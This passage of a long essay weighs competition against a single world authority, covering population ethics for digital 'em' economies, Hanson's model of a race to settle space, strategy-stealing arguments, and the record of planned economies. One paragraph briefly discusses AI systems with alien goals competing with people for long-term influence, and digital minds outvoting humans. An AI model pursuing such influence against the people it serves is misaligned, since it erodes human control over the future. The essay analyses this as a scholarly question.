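The simplest way to reverse the ranking is to require more than a life barely worth living. On a critical-level view, adding a person improves the world only if her wellbeing is above some positive level. The value of a population is then

*N* × (*Q* − α)

where *N* is the number of people, *Q* their average wellbeing and α the critical level. If α is 0.2, ten billion people at 80 have a value of 798 billion. Ten trillion people at 0.1 have a value of *minus* 1 trillion, because each of them falls short of the critical level by 0.1. A change of 0.2 on a scale where an excellent life scores 80 is enough to turn Hanson's good outcome into a terrible one.

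The problem with this view is that adding people whose lives are good for them can make the world worse. Adding 1,000 people at 0.1 lowers the value by 100, while adding one person at −10, whose life is full of suffering, lowers it by only 10.2. On this view, it is therefore better to add the suffering person than the 1,000 others. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion.

The average view has a similar problem. It ranks populations by average wellbeing, so an average of 80 ranks above an average of 0.1. But adding one tortured person to a happy population may lower the average less than adding many people whose lives are fairly good. One reader of the 2014 Econlib post argued in the spirit of the average view. The post compared a small country with a populous one that had more people at every level of happiness, and claimed that even the least happy were "better alive than dead".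 The reader would rather be born in the smaller country, because someone born in the populous one had a 98% chance of being in the unhappiest group. This is a good reason for choosing where to be born if one is certain to be born somewhere, but it leaves out the people who would never exist if the populous country were smaller.

On a critical-range view, adding lives with welfare between two levels makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly equal in value. If the range extends from slightly below the neutral level to well above it, this view avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion, but it leaves many populations unranked. Ten trillion lives at 0.1 would be neither better nor worse than ten billion at 80, so Hanson could not call the em world an improvement and Armstrong could not call it a decline.

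On person-affecting views, the fact that someone would have a good life is no reason to create them. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Some versions still count creating a miserable person as bad. On those versions, good em lives cannot make up for bad ones, so MacAskill's 10% would make the em population bad overall.

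No theory escapes difficulties of this kind. In 2000 the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any ranking based only on wellbeing that meets three reasonable conditions must have at least one of three unwelcome implications. Two are the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion. The third is that a population with perfect equality can be worse than an equally large one with inequality and lower average wellbeing. One of his conditions, which is hard to imagine giving up, is that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other.

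Philosophers have drawn different lessons from such proofs. In a 2021 joint statement, "What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?", Stéphane Zuber and more than two dozen other philosophers and economists agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding that conclusion should no longer be the central aim of research in population ethics. They did not agree that the conclusion is true. If they are right, a critic cannot dismiss Hanson's position just because it is repugnant, but their statement does not give anyone a reason to accept his position.

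### A planner with the same resources

Even a supporter of the total view need not favour competition. If a planner controlled all the resources of the em economy, it could use them to support one trillion lives at a welfare level of 10, instead of ten trillion at 0.1. Total welfare would then be ten times higher.

| Population | Total view | Critical level of 0.2 | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|
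| 10 billion at 80 | 800 billion | 798 billion | 80 |
| 10 trillion at 0.1 | 1 trillion | −1 trillion | 0.1 |
| 1 trillion at 10 | 10 trillion | 9.8 trillion | 10 |

The planner's population has ten times the total wellbeing of the competitive one. It also ranks above the ten billion excellent lives at any critical level below about 9.3. Only the average view still ranks the smallest population highest.

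The prices in the lawyer example show how the same resources could do much more good. An em who earns $1.10 an hour and pays $1 for her hardware has ten cents left. If the planner runs a tenth as many ems on the same budget, each gets $11 and has $10 left after paying for hardware. That is a hundred times as much, so if wellbeing rises in proportion to what is left, each em's wellbeing rises from 0.1 to 10. Extra money probably does less good as people become richer, but the smaller population still has more total wellbeing as long as each em's wellbeing rises more than tenfold.

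Hanson could object that ems would hardly need the extra money, because he expects their comforts to be cheap. If ems on $1.10 an hour already have a welfare level of 5, ten trillion of them have a total welfare of 50 trillion, five times the total for the planner's population. This is a strong reply to the particular numbers. But if many cheap lives are the best use of resources, a planner who wants the greatest total can create them too. Competition could match the best plan only by luck, since it selects minds for what they earn rather than for their welfare.

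Hanson's more likely reply is that real authorities, unlike this planner, would answer to people who already exist, who would restrict the number of ems to protect their own incomes. Shulman and Bostrom also think restrictions are likely. They argue that if people could produce a baby every few minutes, governments would soon limit births, for example by issuing permits or requiring parents to post a bond. Suppose that a world government keeps the population at ten billion people who live at 80. The total is then 800 billion, against 1 trillion under competition, so the total view favours competition after all. With a critical level of 0.2, the world government's outcome is better.

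Whether competition is better than a single world authority depends on what the authority would do with its power. On the total view, a generous authority is better than competition, which is better than an authority that keeps nearly everything for a few people. Hanson was right to tell his questioner that his own preference depended on the alternative.

### Minds designed to live well

The gap between competition and a generous planner would be much larger if there were "super-beneficiaries", Shulman and Bostrom's term for beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries by needing less energy than a human body, running thousands of times faster than a human brain, or not feeling the boredom that makes human pleasures fade.

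They might even feel pleasures far more intense than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. An engineer who designs a mind from scratch would not have to copy this imbalance. She could also build minds larger or smaller than a human's, since human size is unlikely to be the one that produces the most wellbeing for the resources used.

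Competition would do little to produce super-beneficiaries, because they might be no more productive than other minds, and one absorbed in bliss might do no work at all. In a world of many powers, someone with resources to spare would have to pay for them, but a planner who cared about total wellbeing would create them rather than ordinary ems.

Super-beneficiaries could also be a danger to humans. If the only aim is to maximise total wellbeing, they should get all the resources, and humans who are no longer useful should get none. Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might also find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves, since advanced digital minds could make the world so rich that even 0.01%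 would be far more than people have today.

Such a bargain is hard to keep once digital minds outnumber humans. If they can vote, they can change the property laws. If they share equally in a basic income, each payment shrinks as they multiply, until it is too small to keep a human alive. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement, though they recognise that it may be wrong to design someone's preferences to secure her consent.

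Premise 3 is therefore too strong. Lives at a subsistence wage could be good, especially those of the first ems, and several serious views in population ethics allow that adding them would improve the world. It is harder to answer the weaker claim that a competitive world would waste resources that could support far better lives. But that claim favours a singleton only if the singleton would use those resources better, which depends on who controls it.

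## A race to settle space

Beyond the solar system, rival powers could compete for billions of years over far more resources than people have used in all of history. If competition ever uses up all slack (premise 1), it should do so there. The best-known account of such a race, by Hanson, supports the premise, although he defends competition almost everywhere else.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) responded to astronomers writing about the search for alien life. Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves, so those that last long enough to settle the galaxy would be peaceful and have little wish to grow. Hanson instead examined how selection acts on settlers after they set out.

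### Why speed wins at the frontier

Hanson calls stars and other useful places "oases", and the probes that fly between them "seeds". A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land keeps the oasis, because he doubts that anyone could enforce property rights in unsettled places against probes travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

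The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found is

*G* = *R* ÷ (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the resources it has gathered by the time it launches, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. If a colony has a million units of resources, a seed costs one unit, and one seed in a thousand survives, it founds a thousand new colonies.

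Those colonists have far more offspring than they need to keep their place at the frontier. A rival group could build faster seeds that take more resources, or launch them sooner, and found only 500 colonies each time. It would still multiply, and it would arrive first. An even faster group could then outrun its descendants in the same way. This stops only when *G* has fallen to 1, because any faster group would die out. At that point each colony puts nearly all its resources into seeds that never arrive.

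No settler has to enjoy speed for this to happen. Hanson writes in *The Great Filter*, an essay on why we see no aliens, that those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

Colonists trying to expand as fast as possible may still delay leaving. Hanson finds that if the risk of losing a seed is the same for every light-year, frontier colonists stay at an oasis until its growth begins to slow, because waiting lets them launch more or better seeds. He suggests that such settlers would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here had slowed.

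### What the settlers leave behind

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Settlers use whatever supports rapid growth, and they might leave most of a star's light and mass alone because collecting it takes too long. Colonists who fall behind stay longer at each place they settle, but if they keep their ancestors' preferences, they will still hurry after the frontier instead of building a lasting civilization.

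On a mailing list in March 1998, Wei Dai asked whether this pressure would affect only the borders between regions and leave the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but that someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

So the destruction is less complete than the paper's title suggests. A slower civilization could follow the first wave and live on what it left. Hanson calls this possibility perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. He points out that a second wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach only about half the volume, since 0.79³ is 0.49. But even half would provide an enormous amount of slack.

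Observation does little to test the model. One survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. Hanson shows that this is compatible with a wave of settlers having passed through long ago, but he acknowledges that we would see the same thing if nobody had ever set out.

The model depends on many generations of selection. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observes that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so many generations separate the first launch from the distant frontier. Probes that fly directly to remote galaxies would need only a few generations and limited resources. The paper adds that this kind of settlement is not designed for maximum speed, and that competition within the settling species might change it.

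Coordination could also stop the race. In *Rapacious hardscrapple frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the character of future settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In an earlier mailing-list post, Hanson (2003) wrote that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe, a claim Bostrom could also use to defend a singleton.

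### Copying the fastest strategy

The main reply is that settlers can race now and pursue their values later. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman's essay "Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder than Just Spreading" (2012). Shulman imagines one civilization that wants to fill star systems with happy lives and another, the "Locusts", that wants only to expand. The first can do everything the Locusts do until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, and only then start creating happy lives.

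A probe has to carry its values along the way, but this would barely slow it down. It needs a huge store of technical knowledge in any case, and instructions about what to do at the end would add perhaps a billionth to that store. Shulman guesses that the extra weight might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which matters less than chance differences in the distances between stars. Probes could also compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their values would mutate far less than genes do.

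The reply also depends on the race ending. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so there is a last galaxy to settle, and no one has a good reason to burn it for more speed. If space offered new resources forever, even the smallest handicap would eventually be decisive.

Patient settlers would still burn resources for as long as doing so helped them claim more. So even if they kept their share of what remains, as Shulman argues they would, the race would still waste resources. In a comment on the essay, Hanson agreed that settlers who control much of the early frontier could end up with much of the unburned space, provided they had a lot of foresight and self-control.

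Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies similar reasoning to competition with AI. The assumption is that whatever an AI with alien goals could do to gain influence over the distant future, people with the same resources could do too. If people start with 99% of the world's resources, they should then be able to keep about 99% of that influence. The name comes from a game theory argument about some symmetrical games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same plan, so the second player cannot have one.

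This works only if people care enough about the distant future to put off spending. They must also carry out the winning strategy, which they may not understand, so they need AI systems that are as capable as their rivals' and reliably directed at human goals. What they gain must be useful for many purposes, as money is, and they must be able to keep both it and their values until they want to use it.

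People with good values may also find some strategies unacceptable. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk on the long-term future after advanced AI, Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the example of a rival willing to lie, steal or cause suffering. He adds that having to protect fragile human bodies makes people vulnerable in ways that a rival without such bodies is not.

### What a 1% difference in speed costs

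A small loss of speed hardly matters to a lone settler. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a settler who expands 1% slower still reaches about 97% (0.99³) of the volume.

Now suppose that a rival starts ten light-years away and expands 1% faster, and that whoever reaches a place first keeps all of it. In the direction directly away from the rival, the slower settler starts ten light-years ahead but loses one light-year of that lead for every hundred it travels. The rival catches up after about 1,000 light-years and takes everything beyond. If each could have reached ten billion light-years without the other, the slower settler ends up with less than a billionth of a billionth of the volume it could have had.

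The lead lasts for roughly

starting distance ÷ difference in speed

where the difference is a fraction of the rival's speed. The table applies this to two civilizations that can each travel ten billion light-years. It uses simple geometry and treats both as expanding evenly in all directions.

| Starting distance | Difference in speed | Lead lasts for | Slower side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 1% | 1,000 light-years | Almost nothing |
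| 10 light-years | One in a million | 10 million light-years | Almost nothing |
| 10 light-years | One in a trillion | 10 trillion light-years | About half |
| 1 billion light-years | 1% | 100 billion light-years | About 46% |

Hanson and Shulman can both accept this arithmetic. They disagree because Shulman expects the difference in speed to be too small to matter before the race ends, while Hanson expects settlers to keep finding ways to pull ahead. For Shulman to be right about close neighbours, the difference must be well below one part in a billion.

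The speed of light limit somewhat supports Shulman's argument. If patient settlers already travel at 99.9% of the speed of light, no rival can travel more than about 0.1% faster. But even with a 0.1% advantage, a neighbour starting ten light-years behind would catch up within 10,000 light-years. The argument therefore requires both sides to travel at nearly identical speeds, which is plausible if both have reached the same physical limits and neither can gain anything by burning more fuel.

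Settlers also lose far more by stopping to think when they are in a race. A lone settler who could reach ten billion light-years could spend a thousand years deciding what to do with the universe and lose less than a millionth of the volume. But if a rival leaves from the same place at the same speed without stopping to think, it arrives everywhere first. Carlsmith counts this among the ways that strategy-stealing could fail, since less reflective agents may have an advantage even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

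### Rivals who want to burn everything

Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch treats two problems with different solutions as one. In the first, everyone would prefer to stop racing. Suppose one power wants to turn galaxies into happy lives and another wants to turn them into paperclips. If both burn galaxies for speed, both end up with less of what they want, so each gains from an agreement to slow down, though the agreement may be hard to enforce.

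The second problem is a rival that values consumption for its own sake. Carlsmith adopts the name "locusts" for agents that want to grow and burn resources as fast as possible. His example is a locust that burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. It has no reason to agree to slow down, since it values the burning that an agreement would prevent. Other settlers can match its speed only by burning the galaxies they had hoped to use.

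Settlers could still follow Shulman's advice and stop burning resources near the end. The outermost tenth of the distance contains 27% of the reachable volume (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). Settlers who burned everything up to that point could therefore keep a substantial part of what they set out to claim, if the locusts didn't overtake them on the last stretch or attack them afterwards.

The likelihood of locusts depends partly on how much selection occurs. Hanson's model would produce something like them over many generations, but error-correcting probes that make a few long flights would give selection much less variation and far fewer generations to act on. Someone could also build locusts deliberately or by mistake, and a single launch might be enough. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, at least against locusts, despite the risks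 of creating an authority strong enough to impose them.

### Three ways to stop an unchosen future

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this has happened before, when farming replaced hunting and gathering. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than foragers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory.

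In his account, such a future could be prevented by a world government, by strong coordination among independent powers, or by a strong advantage for defenders. If it is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have also failed. Someone who put them at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance of an unchosen future. These figures are only an illustration, and Assadi does not defend any particular estimate.

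The argument's weak point is its assumption of inevitability. Corporate taxes stopped falling while still well above zero, partly because competition was imperfect, which is not one of Assadi's three conditions. He answers that fast technological change may protect wasteful customs today, because selection has too little time to remove them before conditions change again. If technology eventually stops improving, selection could have enough time to remove them.

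A world government would have to last, because, as Assadi points out, one that broke up after a million years would leave most of the future to competition. A government on Earth would also have to wait at least two billion years for a reply to an order sent to a colony a billion light-years away, so it would have to rule mainly through instructions fixed before launch. Independent powers could write an agreement into their probes in the same way, if each could check what the others had launched.

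If defenders had a strong advantage, many value systems could survive side by side without a singleton and without having to trust each other. Bostrom's argument requires that faster-growing societies can dispossess slower ones, which they cannot do if a small force can hold a galaxy against a much larger one. A society with 1% of the galaxies could then spend nearly all its resources on art or happy lives, while its neighbours spent theirs on growth, and still keep what it had.

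Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, whose people could go on hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. That protection ended when navigation improved. In space, such protection might eventually become permanent, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will move groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them.

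Until then, nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. Carlsmith says that people often tell him confidently that defence would win in space, but he is wary of such claims. One reader of his talk guessed that defence had perhaps an 80% chance of winning, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would therefore reduce the future's expected value by about a fifth.

### First claims in space

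Defence protects what a power already holds, but not places that nobody has reached. It may even intensify the race for those places, because a successful first claim would last forever.

Property rights are the proposed remedy. If every power knew in advance which galaxies it would own, it could travel at the most efficient speed and still find them unoccupied. Whether this works depends on how the rights are assigned. The philosopher William MacAskill has warned of "seizers keepers", a rule under which whoever first seizes resources in space keeps them. This rule would make ownership secure but would not end the race, and it could give lasting control to whoever had the best rockets at the start.

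The American government tried both approaches in Oklahoma, on land taken from Native American tribes. In 1889 it opened about two million acres to whoever could stake a claim first. Some 50,000 people raced for plots, and others, later known as "Sooners", sneaked in early. In 1901 it allocated another large tract by lottery, so people no longer gained an advantage by arriving first.

Existing space law settles little about who can own what in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, but governments disagree about what rights companies have to the resources they extract. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own resources they obtain in space.

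Agreeing on a division is easier than enforcing it. A government enforced the results of the Oklahoma lottery. In space, a strong advantage for defenders would protect someone who had seized another's galaxy as well as it protected a rightful owner. The powers would therefore have to enforce the division before launch, while they could still inspect and stop each other. A coalition of independent states could do this, but it would have to catch every unauthorised probe. A defender of the singleton can fairly argue that one authority would do this more reliably, although on Bostrom's broad definition a permanent coalition would itself be a singleton.

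Premise 1 is more plausible in space than it was for taxes or fisheries, because a tiny but lasting advantage in speed could decide who gets nearly everything. Even so, some slack could survive. Patient settlers could keep a large share if physical limits made everyone almost equally fast and the settlers could defend their claims.

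## Planned and market economies in the twentieth century

According to premise 5, a singleton would do better than a world of competing powers, even allowing for its own dangers. Nobody has lived under one, but by the 1980s about a third of humanity lived under governments that tried to direct whole economies from the centre. Their record gives some idea of how well one authority can decide what everyone produces, and of what happens when it makes a mistake. Economists were arguing about how well central planning could work before there was much of a record.

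### Mises, Lange and the price of steel

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a society in which the community owns all the factories, land and machines. People there can still trade consumer goods. If everyone receives coupons for cigars, cigarettes and beer, they will swap them, and the swaps will show how many cigarettes a cigar is worth. But nobody buys or sells a blast furnace, so it has no price, and planners can't work out what a project costs.

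Suppose a planner can build a bridge from 100 tonnes of steel or 500 tonnes of concrete. If steel costs $600 a tonne and concrete $100, the concrete bridge is $10,000 cheaper. Those prices reflect what other people would pay to use the same materials elsewhere, such as steel in ships or tractors. Without prices, engineers can tell the planner that both bridges will stand, but not which one takes less away from everyone else.

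The Polish economist Oskar Lange credited Mises with making socialists face the problem, but replied in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. In his model, which Jacek Kochanowicz summarises in the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, households buy what they like and a planning board sets the prices of steel and other inputs. Managers must produce as cheaply as they can at those prices. The board raises the price of steel if managers order 1,200 tonnes and only 1,000 are available, and lowers it if steel piles up. Lange thought this would work as well as a market, with more equal incomes and less erratic investment.

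Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, asked why the managers would follow the rules. A business owner who wastes steel loses her own money, but a state manager doesn't. The board would need inspectors to catch managers who cheated, and the inspectors would have to work out what each factory could have done instead.

### Knowledge that nobody can send to the centre

Hayek's best-known argument, made in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), is that planners would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", even if a committee of experts commanded most scientific knowledge. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. This knowledge is useful for a few days and appears in no statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality or location.

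People who make local decisions also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and they can learn it from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know why it has become scarce. Hayek claims only that they move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, not that they all adjust perfectly.

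Soviet planners mostly gave orders. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, describes the results. A manager judged by the number of products he made did better with ten million defective ones than with slightly fewer excellent ones. Allocation was the larger problem, because a good factory could stand idle if it lacked a single part.

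### Germany and Korea

After 1945, the division of Germany and Korea placed people with the same language and history under different economic systems. Incomes in the two parts of Germany had been about equal before the war. By the late 1980s, output per person in East Germany was, by most estimates, between a third and a half of the West German level.

East and West Germany differed in more than planning. The Soviet Union took perhaps a third of East Germany's industrial capacity as reparations, while West Germany received American aid. The East also lost many of its skilled workers to the West. But reparations ended in the early 1950s, and the East still failed to catch up in the following decades, even though a poorer country could have gained a lot by copying its neighbour's technology.

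In Korea, the planned economy started ahead. The North had most of the peninsula's heavy industry and electricity, and it was probably richer per person than the South until around 1970. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimated that income per person in 2024 was about 1.7 million won in the North and 50 million won in the South, a ratio of roughly 29 to 1. The bank values northern output largely at southern prices, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but no plausible correction would remove the gap.

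Sanctions and the loss of Soviet aid explain only part of the income gap between North and South Korea. According to the Bank of Korea, southern incomes were already more than five times northern ones in 1990, before the Soviet Union collapsed and long before the United Nations imposed sanctions in 2006. Dictatorship explains less of the gap than one might expect, because the South was also under authoritarian rule for most of the period until 1987. Its government also intervened heavily in the economy, drawing up five-year plans and steering cheap loans to favoured companies. But those companies had to sell their goods abroad, where customers could refuse them. Korea is therefore evidence against replacing markets, but not against a government that directs some investment.

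### China's famine and its return to household farming

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward. It merged China's farms into huge communes and took peasants away from the harvest to make steel in backyard furnaces. Local officials competed to report record crops. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. It took grain from the villages, assuming they had plenty, and was still exporting grain in 1959. By 1960 the harvest had fallen below 145 million tonnes.

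In a 2015 study, Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared give a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths in the countryside during China's Great Famine. They found that death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person, the opposite of the usual pattern. Planners had set high quotas for productive regions based on past harvests and did not adjust them when the harvests failed. The government took grain according to these outdated figures, even though villagers knew how much they had.

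Markets do not prevent every famine. Two to three million people died in Bengal in 1943, under British rule and with a private grain trade. China's famine stands out for how long the error continued after people had noticed it. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in July 1959. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against officials who shared Peng's doubts, and the worst year of the famine followed.

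Some Chinese provinces let families farm their own plots in the early 1960s, and food production recovered, but Mao ended the practice in 1962. Farmers went back to working in teams, often of twenty to thirty households, that shared the harvest. If a farmer in a team of 25 households worked extra hours and raised the harvest by 25 kilograms, her own family received about one. Under household farming, which spread after Mao's death in 1976, a family delivered a fixed quota and kept or sold the rest, so her family could keep or sell all 25. Nearly every team had switched to household farming by the end of 1983.

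Justin Yifu Lin (1992) estimated how much the switch to household farming contributed, using differences in when provinces made it. Crop output grew by about 42% between 1978 and 1984, and Lin attributed roughly half of that growth to household farming and about a third to greater use of fertiliser. The gain from household farming was mostly a single jump, and growth slowed once every province had switched.

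This is better evidence than the German or Korean comparison because the same party ruled the same villages throughout. It mainly supports the argument about incentives, since the farmers had known all along how to grow more but had little reason to.

### The Soviet Union before 1970

Soviet growth is evidence that central planning did not always fail. The Soviet Union's income per person roughly quadrupled between 1928 and 1970, according to Angus Maddison's figures. The economic historian Robert Allen argues in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that few countries other than Japan did better over that period, and that most countries as poor as the Soviet Union in 1928 did much worse.

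Allen thinks planning suited a country with millions of underemployed peasants. The Soviet state put a large share of output into steel and machinery to build more factories. It told those factories to meet output targets even at a loss, so they hired workers whom a profit-seeking firm would have turned away. Those workers had produced so little on the farms that moving them to industry raised total output. Allen estimates that industry could have grown nearly as fast without the forced collectivisation of farms, which led to a famine that killed millions in 1932 and 1933.

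Soviet growth slowed sharply after 1970. The supply of spare farm labour had run out, and Allen adds that the leadership made expensive mistakes, investing heavily in old factories and remote Siberian oil and gas while the military absorbed much of the country's research. In his view, the same central direction that had let leaders carry out good decisions quickly also let them carry out bad ones just as thoroughly.

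William Easterly and Stanley Fischer (1995) reached a less favourable verdict, finding that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. The two accounts are largely compatible. A single authority can mobilise resources for a clear goal, such as building the kind of steelworks other countries already have, but it seems to do worse when nobody yet knows what to build.

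### Planning inside firms

Market economies also contain a lot of planning. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), quotes the economist Herbert Simon's image of a visitor from Mars who sees firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green over both America and the Soviet Union, because most people work inside organisations, where they take instructions from a boss.

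Some firms direct their branches in detail. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops that in the 1980s began using a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers there decided what each store would stock.

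Hayek's argument does not imply that every decision belongs with the person on the spot. But unlike a national planner, a firm that plans can buy its supplies at market prices and judge its plan by whether it makes a profit. A firm's mistakes also do less damage. When the cookie chain Mrs. Fields lost money in 1988 and closed dozens of shops, its customers could buy cookies elsewhere.

### Can computers solve the equations?

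Lange came to think that computers had solved the problem Hayek raised. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he described the market as a slow calculating device from the age before electronics. He wrote that planners could now solve all the equations for supply and demand on a computer in less than a second. He admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, in which case planners would still need the market. But he thought computers would be better than the market at planning long-term investment, because today's prices reflect today's wants, and nobody demands television sets, for example, before there is a television industry.

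Shalizi checked how large the calculation would be. By one count, the Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983. A planner who wants the best possible mix has to solve an optimisation problem with at least that many unknowns. For the fastest methods he knew of, computing time grows roughly as

*n*³·⁵

where *n* is the number of unknowns. He generously assumed that a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million of them in one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the plan must also say where each product goes. With 1,000 locations, the calculation takes 1,000³·⁵ times as long. That is about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years.

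This looked more decisive in 2012 than it does now. The fastest supercomputers do roughly ten million times as much arithmetic per second as a desktop computer did then. If one of them could divide the work perfectly, which it can't, it would finish in under an hour. But the estimate depends heavily on how detailed the plan is. With a million locations instead of a thousand, the same supercomputer would need about three million years. Accepting a slightly worse plan saves little time, and fixed costs make the problem harder. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much empty as full. No general method can handle large numbers of such all-or-nothing choices efficiently.

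Planners could split the problem into pieces and let a separate computer handle each one. Shalizi points out that each computer would then act much like a firm, and the computers would need something like prices to coordinate. Trade between pairs of buyers and sellers can approach a workable set of prices in a time that grows only as the square of the number of products. A thousandfold increase in products then multiplies the time by a million instead of 30 billion, though the final prices depend on who happens to trade with whom.

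Someone also has to give the computer a goal, which means specifying the relative value of every product, such as how many towels a nappy is worth. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in millions of details, each of which favours some people over others. Markets avoid this problem by giving more weight to people with more money, which Shalizi considers a bad set of values in an unequal society. To improve on markets, a world authority would need a better way to weigh people's wants, and nobody has proposed one that works at this scale.

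### Getting people to tell the truth

Planning by computer depends on accurate data. According to *Optimizing things in the USSR*, one researcher who worked on Soviet planning complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data. Deliberate lies are a worse problem than such errors. A manager whose factory can make 1,000 tonnes of steel may report that it can make only 800 to get an easy target. A faster computer doesn't fix this, because it still calculates the plan from the false figure.

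Planners can, to some extent, reward managers for reporting honestly what they can produce. In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced a type of bonus scheme that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1976. Under such a scheme, a manager might receive two roubles for every tonne he promises and one for every tonne he delivers above his promise, but lose three for every tonne he falls short. If he can make 1,000 tonnes and does so, he earns 2,000 roubles by promising 1,000 tonnes, but only 1,900 by promising 900 or 1,100.

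| Promise | Bonus |
|---|---|
| 800 tonnes | 1,600 + 200 = 1,800 roubles |
| 1,000 tonnes | 2,000 roubles |
| 1,100 tonnes | 2,200 − 300 = 1,900 roubles |

Under this bonus scheme, a manager earns the most by promising what his factory can actually make. But once planners know that it can make 1,000 tonnes, they may expect 1,100 the following year for the same bonus. A manager who foresees this does better to hide his factory's capacity, unless the planners can commit to not using what they learn. A very powerful authority may find it especially hard to make that commitment credible, since nobody could enforce it.

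### What AI changes

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that advanced AI weakens both of Hayek's objections. It can turn what a shopkeeper knows into data that headquarters can use, and it can process far more of that data than any group of managers. They illustrate this with a model of a company that can either own its local branches or leave them to their managers.

Consider a café manager who knows what her neighbourhood likes to eat. If she can't pass that knowledge on, headquarters gains nothing by owning her ovens, because it cannot use them well without her. Owning them herself gives her more reason to learn about her customers. The model therefore favours local ownership. Once AI can capture what she knows, central ownership is better whenever

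λ > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of cafés, *K* is the number headquarters can coordinate, and λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. The share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could realise on her own is α. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed 2.4 if headquarters can coordinate only half of them. If AI lets it coordinate all 100, λ only has to exceed 1.2.

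Some evidence fits this prediction. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today, and studies link growing concentration to spending on information technology. But that trend began long before modern AI, and the growth of large firms doesn't show that a single planner could replace them all.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also flow from the centre outwards. Much of a café chain's expertise in marketing and supply is at headquarters, and an independent owner with a good AI system might no longer need the chain. He also doubts that a model of one company supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect many specialised AI systems to trade with each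 other, because using the most powerful model for every task would cost too much. But they note that copies of one model could coordinate much more easily than people do, which would also help a central planner.

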